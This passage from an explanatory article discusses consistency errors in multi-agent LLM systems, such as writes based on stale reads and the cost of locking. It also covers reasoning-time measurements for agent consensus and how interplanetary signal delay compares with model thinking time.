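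Khan argues that existing consistency models do not transfer directly to such agents. A database transaction is usually short, so the database can lock the data it has read or keep a fixed snapshot. A language model may take minutes to answer. In that time the tools available to it may change, and it may do things nobody can undo, such as sending an email or a payment.

Linearizability sets no limit on how long an operation may last, so the whole sequence of reading, thinking and writing can count as one operation. The problem is more that other agents may then have to wait while one of them thinks, or that an agent may have to discard its work because the data have changed. Khan does not claim a new theory of concurrency, and describes the errors as relatives of ones that database researchers already know.

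In tests with real models, agents wrote results based on old reads in 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions, depending on the workload. Khan designed the two extreme workloads to produce very low and very high rates, so the figures do not measure how common the problem is. The study also reproduces a real case in deer-flow, an agent program from ByteDance, in which one update silently erased another.

Preventing these errors was affordable. Checking before each write whether the data had changed added about 8% to the text the models processed in one workload. Locking the data in advance raised costs to as much as 1.6 times the original with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures apply to agents that can check a shared record almost instantly, whereas checking a record on another planet takes 20 minutes.

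### Thinking time and signal time

In today's teams, agents mostly wait for each other to finish thinking. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how long GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 took per round when they worked on the same questions and compared their answers.

| Questions | Fastest model | Middle model | Slowest model |
|---|---|---|---|
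| School mathematics | 1.3 seconds | 4.4 seconds | 15.2 seconds |
| General knowledge | 2.5 seconds | 5.8 seconds | 45.0 seconds |
| Competition mathematics | 5.8 seconds | 29.4 seconds | 370.6 seconds |

A signal needs about 0.2 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth and back by cable. That is at most 15% of the shortest time in the table and about 0.05% of the longest. Nearly all the rest is spent computing or waiting for a computer to become free. A team that waits for everyone is as slow as its slowest member, and it cannot solve this by dropping one model, because different models were slowest in different rounds.

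Ruan and colleagues therefore let a team stop as soon as enough members agree and their agreement has lasted. This was 1.2 to 20 times faster than existing methods, and accuracy stayed within 2.5%. They argue that standard consensus protocols such as Paxos and Raft do not suit these agents, because a majority may disappear once the agents read each other's reasoning. In one example, two of three agents first answer 17, but after the exchange two of the three answer 13, which is correct.

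This is a good reason not to treat the first majority as the best answer, but a team can still use a consensus protocol to record which answer it has adopted. The record stays fixed even if a member later changes its mind, and the agent needs that once it has promised the fuel to someone.

Between Earth and Mars, a question and its reply spend 20 minutes in transit, more than three times as long as the slowest model needed for a round of competition mathematics. Processing time adds to the transit delay. If news from Earth takes 10 minutes to arrive and the Mars site takes 6 minutes to process it, the site acts on information that is 16 minutes old. If the site were a million times faster, processing would take less than a millisecond, but the information would still be 10 minutes old.
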